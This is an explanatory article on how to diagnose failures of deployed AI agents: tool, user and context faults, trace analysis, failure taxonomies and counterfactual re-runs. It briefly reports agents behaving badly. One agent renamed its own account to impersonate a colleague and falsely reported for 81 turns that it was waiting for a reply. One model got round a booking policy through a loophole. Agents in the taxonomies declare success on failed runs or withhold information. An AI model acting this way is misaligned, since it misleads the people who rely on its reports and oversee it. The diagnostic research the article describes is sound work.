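# Failures of deployed AI agents that arise from users, tools and context

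## What counts as an interaction failure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks. It may search a database, edit files, send messages or book a flight, usually over many steps and with little supervision. Agents often get such tasks wrong, sometimes because the model chooses badly from complete and correct information, and sometimes because it chooses sensibly but a search result is missing entries or the request leaves out what the user cares about most.

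An *interaction failure* is one that the same model would have avoided if a tool, a user, the text in its context or another actor had contributed something different. An *internal fault* is a defect in the model that causes failure even when its inputs and surroundings are sound. The two need different repairs. If a search tool drops results, a company that replaces its model will see the new model fail in the same way. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, argues that engineers often blame the model's reasoning for failures caused by unstable tools, vague requests and contradictory instructions.

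### The agent loop

Agents work in a cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program called the *harness* combines the user's request, some standing instructions, a list of the available tools and facts such as the current folder into a single text. It sends this text to the *model*, the trained network that produces language. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a flight search for a given date. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

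A model's *context* is the text it receives at a given step. The model can use only this text and what it learned in training. Every message and tool result adds to the context, and each model has a maximum length it can process. When the context in Codex passes a set threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute, a process called compaction. A detail dropped in compaction can no longer affect the model's choices unless a later tool call brings it back.

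The *environment* is the tools, data, files, users and other actors that the agent acts on or gets information from. The *trace* is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a booking agent's trace can end with a confirmation message even though the airline's database contains no reservation.

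Writers disagree about what the word "agent" covers. Bolin uses it for the harness, and *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the model. Anthropic and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) use it for both together. The wider sense suits diagnosis better, because users encounter the two together while engineers can change either one alone. It also includes failures that no model caused. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one model directs several others. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the directing model, and the harness then issued a final answer that no model had written.

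### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing settled most of the vocabulary for such cases before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. This wording is useful because somebody has to decide what caused a wrong value, even when a log records the value itself.

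A fault can cause an error, and an error can cause a failure, but neither step is certain. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. An error can remain unnoticed in memory, and many errors never reach the user because the system overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent run that shows the chain from fault to error to failure. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead of looking Turner up in the directory, the agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The fault is the decision to rename the account. The error is the false assumption in the agent's context that Turner had received the question.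 The failure is that the run ended with no repository and no server. To an engineer who looked only at the last 81 turns, Turner would seem to be at fault for not replying.

### Where the boundary runs

Avižienis and colleagues define a system as anything that interacts with other things, which make up its environment. Faults inside the boundary between the system and its environment are internal, and those outside it are external. *Interaction faults* arise during use, when something in the environment (a user, an administrator, another service, a source of information or an intruder) acts on the system, so they are all external.

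An external fault usually does damage only in combination with a vulnerability, which the taxonomy defines as an internal fault that lets an external one cause harm. For example, a search tool that silently drops results will mislead only an agent that fails to check whether the list is complete. An interaction failure can therefore be partly the model's fault. The term means only that the model would have got the task right with sound input.

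Every component is a system with its own boundary, so the same defect can be an internal or external fault depending on where the analyst draws the boundary. When one component serves another, a failure of the provider is an external fault for the receiver. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) apply this rule in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents call tools. If a bug makes a tool server return wrong prices, the bug is an internal fault for the company that runs the server. For the agent that receives the prices, the server's failure is an external fault. If one firm sells the agent and the server as a single product, a customer who draws the boundary around that product will classify the bug as internal.

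The harness is hard to classify because it is part of the agent but outside the model. If it fills the context with irrelevant text, the fault is internal to the agent but external to the model. Whether a fault counts as internal therefore depends on which boundary is used. The boundary around the model is the one to use when deciding whether to change the model or something else. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of faults in agent software, found that faults frequently emerge at this boundary, where the model's reasoning meets conventional program logic.

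### Accidents in which no part fails

Some accidents involve no defective part, though thinking in terms of a chain from fault to failure can lead people to look for one. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson distinguishes component failure accidents from what the sociologist Charles Perrow called system accidents, which arise from interactions among parts that each do what their designers intended.

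Her example is a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. Catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the open air. The sensor, the computer and the valve had all worked to specification, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident.

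Avižienis and colleagues also account for this case through specification faults, in which a system complies with its written specification and the result is still unacceptable. The reactor's "leave everything as it is" rule is an example. In practice, an investigator trained on fault chains looks for the thing that was wrong, while one who follows Leveson looks for a constraint on the interaction that nobody enforced. Here, that constraint is that catalyst must never run without enough cooling.

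Accidents of this kind happen in ordinary office work. Song and colleagues studied agents that manage medical records through a tool which, to save resources, returns only part of a patient's record by default. The tool worked as designed, but the agents were often unaware that the record was incomplete and based later steps on it. For each of the three models tested, at least 90% of the failures on these medical tasks were failures to find all the necessary data.

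### One booking in four versions

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight tomorrow. The agent books one that costs the user $240, although one at $180 exists. Four different histories could lie behind this result:

- **(a) Missing flights.** The search tool returned 10 of the day's 34 flights and gave no sign that there were more. The $180 flight was not among the ten.
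- **(b) Long context.** The tool returned all 34 flights. The $180 flight sat in the middle of a context that also held the airline's rules, several earlier searches and a long conversation, and the model picked the flight at $240.
- **(c) Unstated need.** The user meant the cheapest flight with a checked bag and did not say so. The agent booked the lowest fare, $150, and the airline then charged $90 for the bag. Another fare, at $180, included one.
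- **(d) Plain mistake.** The request was clear, the context short and the list complete. The model chose the $240 flight anyway.

Iannillo and colleagues class problems like the missing flights in version (a) as content failures, in which a result arrives but is wrong or unusable. In a timing failure, the result arrives late or never. The content failure in version (a) is hard to notice because a list of ten flights looks like any other list of flights. When Iannillo and colleagues had a language model sort problem reports from public MCP projects, it classed 10,393 of 14,829 failures as explicit error messages and only 1,939 as well-formed results with wrong content. People report what they notice, so the true share of well-formed but wrong results is probably higher. The tool in version (a) is defective if its documentation says it returns every flight. If the documentation says it returns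 only the first ten, the tool and the model both worked as they should, and the booking is a small system accident.

In version (c), it is debatable whether the agent failed, because it met the request as stated but missed the need behind it. Avižienis and colleagues observe that failures can be "subjective and disputable" for this reason. Anthropic reports a similar case from Terminal-Bench, a set of test tasks for agents that work on a command line. An agent can do good work and still fail if the task asks for a script without saying where to save it and the automatic check looks in one particular place. In a simulated airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the test's rules but got the customer a better result by finding a loophole in the booking policy. Wang and colleagues blame the specification only where the agent could not have known better. If the user's profile shows a checked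 bag on every past trip, the user's failure to mention one does not fully explain the booking.

Versions (b) and (d) are the hardest to tell apart, because in both traces the right flight is in the context and the model names the wrong one. Song and colleagues saw this problem in an agent that collected the correct handling times for a set of customer cases but miscalculated their average. When they gave the same model only the list of times, it consistently got the answer right. They concluded that the model was able to do the calculation and that the surrounding text had distracted it.

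The conclusion is reasonable but a little broad. Cutting a context down to one list changes its length, the position of the figures and the number of competing instructions at the same time, so the test shows that the model can do the sum but not which part of the context interfered. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, which newer models have since surpassed. A later model might find the $180 flight in the same context where an earlier one failed, so version (b) describes how one particular model handles one particular context.

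### Three criteria for assigning the failure

People can disagree about where to assign a failure even when they know everything that happened. Leveson shows this with the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. The pilot asked for clearance to fly the approach named Rozo and later typed R into the flight computer. R was the code for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Nobody disputes that the pilot made the request and then typed R, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between the two events, including a skipped check by the crew, a chart whose codes did not match the computer's, poor training and the lack of an international standard. Each explanation accounts for the whole sequence. Investigators choose how far back to go on practical grounds, and those who want someone to blame tend to stop when they find a suitable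 candidate.

Three criteria are used in practice to attribute an agent's failure, and it helps to settle which one is being used before arguing about a particular case. The *origin* criterion assigns the failure to the component that first failed to deliver what it should have. Under the *re-run* criterion, an engineer corrects the input, runs the same model again and calls the failure internal only if it persists. The *repair* criterion assigns the failure to the place where a fix would take the least work. With plausible assumptions about how much work each fix would take, the three criteria classify the four bookings as follows.

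| Version | Origin of the fault | Same model, input put right | Cheapest fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Missing flights | Search tool | Succeeds | Search tool: return all flights or state the total |
| (b) Long context | Model | Succeeds | Search tool: sort flights by price |
| (c) Unstated need | User's request | Succeeds | Harness: add an instruction to ask about bags |
| (d) Plain mistake | Model | Still fails | Search tool: sort flights by price |

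In version (b), where the context is long, each criterion points to a different component. The tool returned every flight and the user's request was clear, so the first departure from correct behaviour is the model's choice. Wang and colleagues would record it as a wrong decision on adequate information or as a misread observation, and both labels place the failure in the model. But the same model picks the $180 flight when it sees the 34 flights alone, so the context is responsible and the booking is an interaction failure. The easiest fix is to change the search tool, which worked correctly but could list the lowest price first. Song and colleagues made this change for a shopping agent by having its product tool also return items sorted by price. With GPT-4.1, failures in handling tool results fell from five to one across 30 tasks. They had designed their fixes around failures in those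 same 30 tasks, so the drop overstates how well the method works.

The answers are compatible because people want a diagnosis for different reasons. Someone reconstructing an incident needs to know where the error began, since everything after the first wrong step may result from it. The origin also matters when a customer and a tool supplier dispute who broke an agreement. Someone deciding whether to replace or retrain the model needs the re-run, which provides evidence about whether the model can do the task. An engineer who has to stop the wrong bookings by Friday needs the easiest fix.

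In real traces, too, the step where a failure begins can differ from the step whose correction would have avoided it. Wang and colleagues compared the earliest deviation in each of 88 failed runs with this second, "decisive" step, which human annotators had already marked. In 37 runs, the deviation began before the decisive step. A language model located the deviations, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

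The re-run criterion also has a weakness, which is that "put right" is ambiguous. If it could include writing the answer into the context, almost any model would succeed on the re-run, and even the plain mistake in version (d) would count as an interaction failure. The criterion works only if "putting right" means restoring what the environment or the harness should have supplied, with no extra help. That is easy to specify for the missing flights (the full list) and the unstated bag (the full request). It is harder for the long context, because no one had said the context would be short. If the operator expects the agent to handle conversations of that length, a model that loses a price in one has an internal fault. If the operator never intended conversations that long, the harness should have trimmed the text, and the failure is an interaction failure. The same events in version (b) can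 therefore get either label, depending on a requirement that the operator may never have written down.

The repair criterion, by contrast, is easy to apply but reveals little about the cause. Sorting the tool's results by price fixes both version (b) and version (d), so an engineer cannot tell from a successful fix which of the two occurred. If the user next asks for the shortest layover, which the tool does not sort by, the model from version (b) will choose correctly as long as its context stays short, but the model from version (d) may well choose wrongly again.

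## Finding and labelling the first error in a run

The cause of a failed run often lies much earlier in the trace than the wrong result, where analysts usually start reading. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later, so methods that inspect only the last few steps tend to miss it. It is safer to work forward. The analyst writes down the outcome that a correct run would have produced, divides the task into subtasks, reads from the beginning until a subtask goes wrong and stays wrong, and labels that step.

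### Reading the trace forward

Version (a) of the flight booking, in which the search tool returned 10 of the day's 34 flights, shows why the order matters. Suppose the run went like this:

1. The agent searched for flights on the wrong date.
2. It noticed the mistake and searched again. The tool returned ten flights, the cheapest at $240.
3. The agent chose the $240 flight.
4. It booked the flight and told the user that this was the cheapest one available.

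The correct outcome is a reservation on the $180 flight. To get there, the agent has to get a complete list of flights for the right day, find the lowest price and book that flight. The wrong date in step 1 is a departure from a correct run, but the agent corrected it before it did any harm. The first uncorrected departure is the incomplete list in step 2. Given that list, the choice in step 3 was right. An analyst who worked backwards from the user's complaint would reach step 3 first and might conclude that the model is bad at comparing prices.

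The trace does not show that 24 flights are missing, so the analyst has to repeat the search or look in the airline's database. For version (b), the long context, the analyst instead needs the exact text that the model received when it chose. Transcripts in research datasets often hold only what each agent wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that is closer to real debugging and also logs each agent's full inputs.

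Symptoms come late because later steps tend to rely on a wrong statement once it is in the context. Vinay observes that an invented fact can pass from one module to the next without any error signal. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench*, found such cascades in agents that diagnose outages in computer systems. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, a small reasoning mismatch early in the run often led the agent to depart from the task specification and then lose track of the task altogether. Failed runs with that model contained 5.3 distinct kinds of failure on average, against 2.6 with Gemini-3-Flash, and having more kinds in a trace makes it easier to mistake a consequence for the cause.

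Researchers look for different steps when they locate the first error in a run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest *decisive* error, meaning one whose correction would have saved the run. *AgentRx* (2026) instead marks the first failure from which the agent could not recover, in 170 failed runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, study 1,794 runs of coding agents that work on a command line, and distinguish when a failure begins, when it locks in and when it becomes observable.

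In the booking, the incomplete list is both the earliest uncorrected departure and the decisive error. The point of no return comes later, and if the airline allows refunds within a day of purchase, it comes after the run has ended. Engineers need to know when the error began if they want to prevent it, and how long recovery remains possible if they want to interrupt a run before it does damage.

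Marking the first uncorrected error, rather than the first visible one, matters more as models improve. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing with Insights* that capable agents often repair their own early mistakes, so a dataset that marks the first visible mistake can give too much weight to harmless slips. Finding the root error seems to help with repair. The debugging framework *AgentDebug* isolates that error and gives the agent corrective feedback, which raised task success by 26% in relative terms across three benchmarks. Some of the gain may come simply from giving the agent another attempt with advice.

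### How researchers built the taxonomies

Once the analyst has found the step, a taxonomy supplies the label. Several later studies use the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They derived it from the behaviour of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators. A language model then labelled a larger collection of 1,642 traces, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories:

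| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; derailing from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
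| Task verification | Stopping too early; verifying incompletely or not at all; verifying incorrectly |

None of the three categories is specific to model errors. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains that the system design category includes both violations of the task specification and missing conditions for ending a run. A model that ignores a clear instruction therefore falls into the same category as a harness with no stopping rule, although the two need different fixes.

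Trials of repairs suggest that system design deserves this attention. Sebin and colleagues, who include some of MAST's creators, report that manual changes, such as better prompts for memory failures, improved performance by at most about 15.6%, while structural changes improved it by up to 53%. The structural changes included an extra agent that reminds the others what has happened so far and a state machine, which is a set of fixed rules outside the model that determine when the run may end. Both figures are maxima from separate experiments, so the gap between them does not measure the usual advantage of a structural fix.

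MAST also reflects the systems that its creators studied, in which the agents share a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private context and work for separate people or firms. Three MAST modes (lost history, reset conversations and repeated steps) depend on a shared process, so they do not apply to these agents. New failures also appear, such as an agent never discovering what another agent can do.

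Vinay's 2025 taxonomy separates the model's own failures more clearly from those that arise around it, sorting fifteen failure modes into three groups. Reasoning failures occur inside the model even when the prompt is correct. Input and context failures are present before the model generates anything, as when a request is incomplete or an attacker has hidden instructions in a document. System and operational failures arise afterwards, when the model's output interacts with tools, other agents or business rules. This last group includes failures caused by cost-cutting, as when an operator switches to a smaller model or cuts the text it receives, and users notice the drop in quality long before monitoring detects it.

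The three groups roughly match the distinction between internal faults and interaction failures, but they overlap. A call to a tool that does not exist counts as an operational failure, even though the model invented the tool's name. An agent that drifts from its instructions because they conflict with something else in its context fits two of Vinay's modes, one classed as a reasoning failure and the other as an input failure. Vinay worked from published studies and did not test whether two people would label the same trace the same way.

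Vinay also uses several of MAST's failure names but groups them differently. MAST classes both repeated steps and lost conversation history as system design problems, while Vinay classes repetition as a reasoning failure and lost history as a context failure. An engineer therefore cannot compare category totals from two reports on similar agents without checking which list each report used.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* draws on software repairs instead of agent runs. The study sampled 385 faults from 13,602 problem reports and code changes in 40 public projects and sorted them into 34 types by the part of the software where each fault lay. The two most common root causes were data schema mismatches (28.0%), in which one component produces data in a form that another does not accept, and dependency drift (21.9%), in which a change to an outside library breaks the agent's code. In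 a survey, 145 developers rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average, and 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had encountered. Some wanted it to cover more about coordination between agents and how to observe what an agent is doing.

The survey shows that developers recognise these faults, but the sample does not measure how often each kind occurs in use. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications. The researchers also removed user mistakes and problems that nobody could reproduce. A model's poor choice rarely leads to a code change, so a list built from code changes is likely to contain many faults in harnesses and tools and few mistakes by models.

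Combining the lists does not remove these differences. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) groups the failures from 27 earlier papers into six clusters. One cluster covers measurement problems, where the fault may lie in the test instead of the agent.

### The four bookings under two taxonomies

Neither MAST nor Vinay's list fits the flight bookings exactly, and the nearest labels differ in all four cases:

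| Version | MAST | Vinay |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Missing flights | Incomplete verification (task verification) | External tool failure (operational) |
| (b) Long context | Disobeying the task specification (system design) | Loss of context (input and context) |
| (c) Unstated need | Failing to ask for clarification (inter-agent misalignment) | Incomplete prompt (input and context) |
| (d) Plain mistake | Disobeying the task specification (system design) | Failure to follow task constraints (reasoning) |

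MAST has no failure mode for a tool that returns incomplete data, as in the case of the missing flights. Its closest label is for an agent that did not check the list. This is true here, but an engineer using that label would investigate the agent first, whereas one using Vinay's label would investigate the tool. The taxonomy of Song and colleagues, which focuses on the exchange between an agent and its environment, fits this case better than either.

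When a user leaves a need unstated, MAST's label refers to the question the agent did not ask, while Vinay's label for the same exchange refers to the information the user did not give. Which label is more useful depends on whether the operator can change how users write their requests or only how the agent responds.

MAST gives the same label to an error caused by a long context and a plain mistake. Vinay offers a separate label for each, but their traces look alike, so an analyst with only the trace cannot tell which to apply. "Loss of context" also doesn't fit well, because it describes text that has dropped out of the model's view, and the $180 flight was still in view.

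Bi and colleagues use two more exact terms. *Insufficient context*, which describes version (a), means that essential information never reached the model. *Context miss*, which describes version (b), means that the model overlooked something in its history. But context miss would also fit version (d), so even these terms cannot distinguish a model that was distracted by the surrounding text from one that cannot compare prices.

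### How well language models find the step

Reading long traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to use language models instead. Zhang and colleagues built the first dataset for this purpose, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, but they were unsure about some of the labels.

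Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as the judge. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it receives the steps one at a time and decides after each whether the decisive error has occurred. In binary search, it decides which half of the transcript contains the error and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

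*Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which the judge identifies the labelled step. *Agent accuracy* is the share in which it identifies the right agent, even if it picks the wrong one of that agent's steps. If three agents each take 10 steps in a 30-step run, a random guess has a one-in-three chance of identifying the right agent and a one-in-thirty chance of identifying the right step. An engineer who learns only which agent was responsible still has to read that agent's ten steps to find the error.

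Newer models do better, especially at finding the agent. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on part of Who&When:

| Model | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
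| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs. If so, Opus 4.8 found the step with the first error in just one more long run than Opus 5 did. Results have improved since 2025, but it is hard to tell by how much because the earlier figures cover a different selection of runs.

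Adding structure to a trace helps mainly when the trace is short. Bi and colleagues' tool, AgentScope, turns a trace into a graph of reasoning and actions, then checks each step against rules, such as that an action must match the purpose the agent gave for it. In its best configuration, it found the step with the first error in 77.8% of the short runs but only 34.5% of the long ones.

Because human labels are expensive and open to dispute, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) created failures deliberately for *Who&When Pro*. They took runs in which an agent had succeeded, replayed the beginning exactly, injected an error at a chosen step and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if the injected error made it fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the responsible agent, the step and the type of error are known in advance.

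An injected error can leave traces that a natural one would not. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs with injected errors in which an agent played a text game. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found it in all 311, even though it scored each step without seeing the others. The same kind of classifier was right in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from a second agent system.

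Diagnosis normally requires comparing steps, which that classifier cannot do. In one run, the agent declares that a book is ready to put in place, although an earlier step records that the book was not there. The classifier picked out the faulty step from its wording alone. Xu and Gao leave open whether the wording reveals that the error was injected or simply states the mistake plainly. Either way, a high score on these runs does not show that a judge has compared steps.

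Training a judge on such labels can make the problem worse. In the text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the injected error. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but they had come to depend on where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error and left the error unchanged, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most 9 points.

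Results on injected errors may also not carry over to natural ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both, a classifier that saw only the words of the current turn found 65.7% of the injected errors but 20.0% of the natural failures. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural failures. Part of this gap may come from differences between the tasks, since every coding failure in the set was injected. Training on manufactured failures can still help. *AgenTracer*, a small model trained on injected faults and replayed runs, outperformed much larger models by up to 18.18% on the original Who&When, whose failures arose naturally.

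The same caution applies to the claim that models' internal activity contains information missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to pick out the faulty step. When asked, the small model Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short runs, while a probe of its activity found it in 47.6%. The activity evidently contained the information in some form, but a probe also learns from labels, so it may pick up patterns in where errors tend to occur as well as any information about what went wrong.

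All these scores have a more basic limitation for interaction failures, because the judge has to name an agent or one of its steps and cannot answer "the search tool returned an incomplete list". *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) began with 100 failed runs of agents that use tools and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. That is sensible for a study of agents' mistakes, but it excludes the cases in which blaming the agent would be wrong. Most of these benchmarks also accept only one answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several valid attributions for one failure, which suits cases like the long-context booking, where more than one component could reasonably be blamed.

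### Labels and causes

Even a correct label records only what accompanied the failure. Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 runs of agents that diagnose outages, and they call incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, the strongest predictor of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the rates for the same three models:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
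|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

If half of Kimi-K2's runs failed, a run with this label would have about a two-in-three chance of having failed. The label is useful for deciding which runs to inspect, but many runs with the same defect end well. Sebin and colleagues list incorrect verification as a fatal flaw in one part of their article and as a recoverable one in another. Repeated steps, also a failure mode in MAST, appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, often because the job requires checking a system several times.

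Part of the association may follow from the definition. When an agent declares success at the end of a failed run, an annotator who knows the outcome will usually conclude that the agent verified its work incorrectly, so the label only records the failure a second time.

A label also doesn't show whether removing the defect would have changed the result. In version (a), an engineer might respond to the label "incomplete verification" by making the agent check its choice against the search results. The $240 flight would still pass that check, because it was the cheapest of the ten that the tool returned.

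## Testing a suspected cause by changing one thing and running again

An engineer can test a suspected defect by removing it and running the agent again. This is a *counterfactual re-run*, a repeat of all or part of a run with one thing changed. Suppose the engineer fixes the search tool in version (a) of the flight booking so that it returns all 34 flights. If the agent then books the $180 flight, the incomplete list caused it to book the $240 one. If it still books the $240 flight, the engineer has to look for another cause.

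### How a re-run works

A re-run has four steps:

1. Restore the world to its state just before the suspected step, including databases, files and the conversation so far.
2. Change one thing, such as the model, a tool's output, the user's message or the history in the context.
3. Let the agent continue on its own to the end, and check the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times, and run the agent equally often from the same point with nothing changed.

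The repeats are necessary because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The effect of a change is therefore a difference between two probabilities:

effect = (probability of success with the change) − (probability of success without it)

A re-run can distinguish versions (b) and (d) of the booking, whose traces look alike. Removing the text around the list of flights raises the success rate if the long context caused the failure, but not if the model simply made a mistake.

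Restarting a run from the middle makes it easier to isolate the effect of a change. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts how a harness manages context, explains that full re-runs are hard to interpret because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. It therefore keeps everything before one decision fixed, edits only the text that the model receives at that point, and compares the decisions made with and without the edit. This method is precise and takes little compute, but a better decision at one step does not guarantee that the whole task succeeds.

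What looks like one change can also alter several things at once. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) lists extra guidance, extra computation, limits on what the agent may do and extra chances to repair mistakes as separate reasons why success may change. An engineer who adds a planning module and gets better results does not yet know which of these helped.

The unchanged runs in step 4 matter because agents sometimes recover without help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well 13 models could diagnose 62 failed runs in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each model named one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continued from that step five times with the replacement and, as a control, five times with its original action. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.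 Without the control, an engineer would have counted those successes as repairs.

The control run has to restart at the same step as the changed run, because the chance of recovery seems to depend on where a run restarts. The same 62 runs had succeeded only 3.5% of the time when restarted at their first irreversible action, though Canale and Soulis had chosen them partly because that rate was low.

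In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in four or five of the five continuations from each replacement, compared with one of five from the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42. All five continuations failed, while three of five succeeded with the original refund. The proposed correction appears to have made failure more likely, though five runs are too few to be sure.

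### When two changes overlap

Often an engineer has more than one suspect. Suppose that a company's booking agent uses an old model and a search tool that cuts off its results. The company tries a new model, a corrected tool and both together, and measures these (invented) success rates:

| | Truncating tool | Corrected tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 70% |
| New model | 65% | 75% |

Switching to the new model adds 25 percentage points with the truncating tool (65 − 40) but only 5 with the corrected tool (75 − 70). Correcting the tool adds 30 points with the old model and 10 with the new one. How much of the problem is due to the model therefore depends on which tool the agent uses.

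The *interaction term* measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects. If the two effects simply added up, making both changes would raise success from 40% to 95%. The actual rate is 75%, so the interaction term is −20 points:

75 − 70 − 65 + 40 = −20

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot control, averages the same expression over many situations. A positive average is consistent with two inputs that complement each other, and a negative average with inputs that are redundant or suppress each other. In the booking example, the new model might search again when a list looks short, and either change would then repair many of the same failures.

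*Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who contributed to it, give each change a single number. The method averages what a change adds over every order in which the changes could be made:

- If the company replaces the model first, the model adds 25 points and the tool then adds 10.
- If it corrects the tool first, the tool adds 30 points and the model then adds 5.

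The model's Shapley value is 15 points, the average of 25 and 5, and the tool's is 20 points, the average of 10 and 30. The two values add up to the whole rise of 35 points, from 40% to 75%, and this property is the method's main attraction.

A report might use these figures to assign 43% of the blame to the model and 57% to the tool. Such percentages can mislead because they rely on an average gain of 15 points from a new model, which the company would not get in either situation it could face. A new model raises the success rate by 25 points if the company cannot change the tool, and by 5 if it has already corrected the tool. The percentages would be the same if the new model alone had reached 55% and the corrected tool alone 60%, but then the effects would add up, and a new model would gain 15 points with either tool. The four success rates are needed to distinguish these two cases.

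Averaging can also hide the fact that a change works only in combination with others. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) tested a search agent in which a model trained by reinforcement learning took over some or all of the four roles. With Llama-3.2-3B, taking over the reasoning role alone improved the score by only 0.1 points, but that role's Shapley value was 10.3. Nearly all its benefit appeared only when the trained model also took over other roles. With Qwen2.5-3B, taking over the reasoning role alone improved the score by 18.8 points and the Shapley value was 20.6, so the Shapley value would have been a fair guide to the effect of changing that role alone.

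Removing one part at a time can make useful instructions look worthless, because if two instructions do the same job, removing either one changes nothing. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) found that scores from single removals often had the wrong sign or added up to several times the real gain.

Measuring every combination of suspected causes is safest, but each additional cause doubles the number of combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five components that surround a model. How the components interfered with each other reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, so a company that replaces its model may have to measure the combinations again.

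### How many runs are enough

Whether a difference such as 40% against 70% is real depends on the number of runs. Researchers usually choose a number that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. The standard approximation for the number of runs in each group is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.4)² ≈ 39

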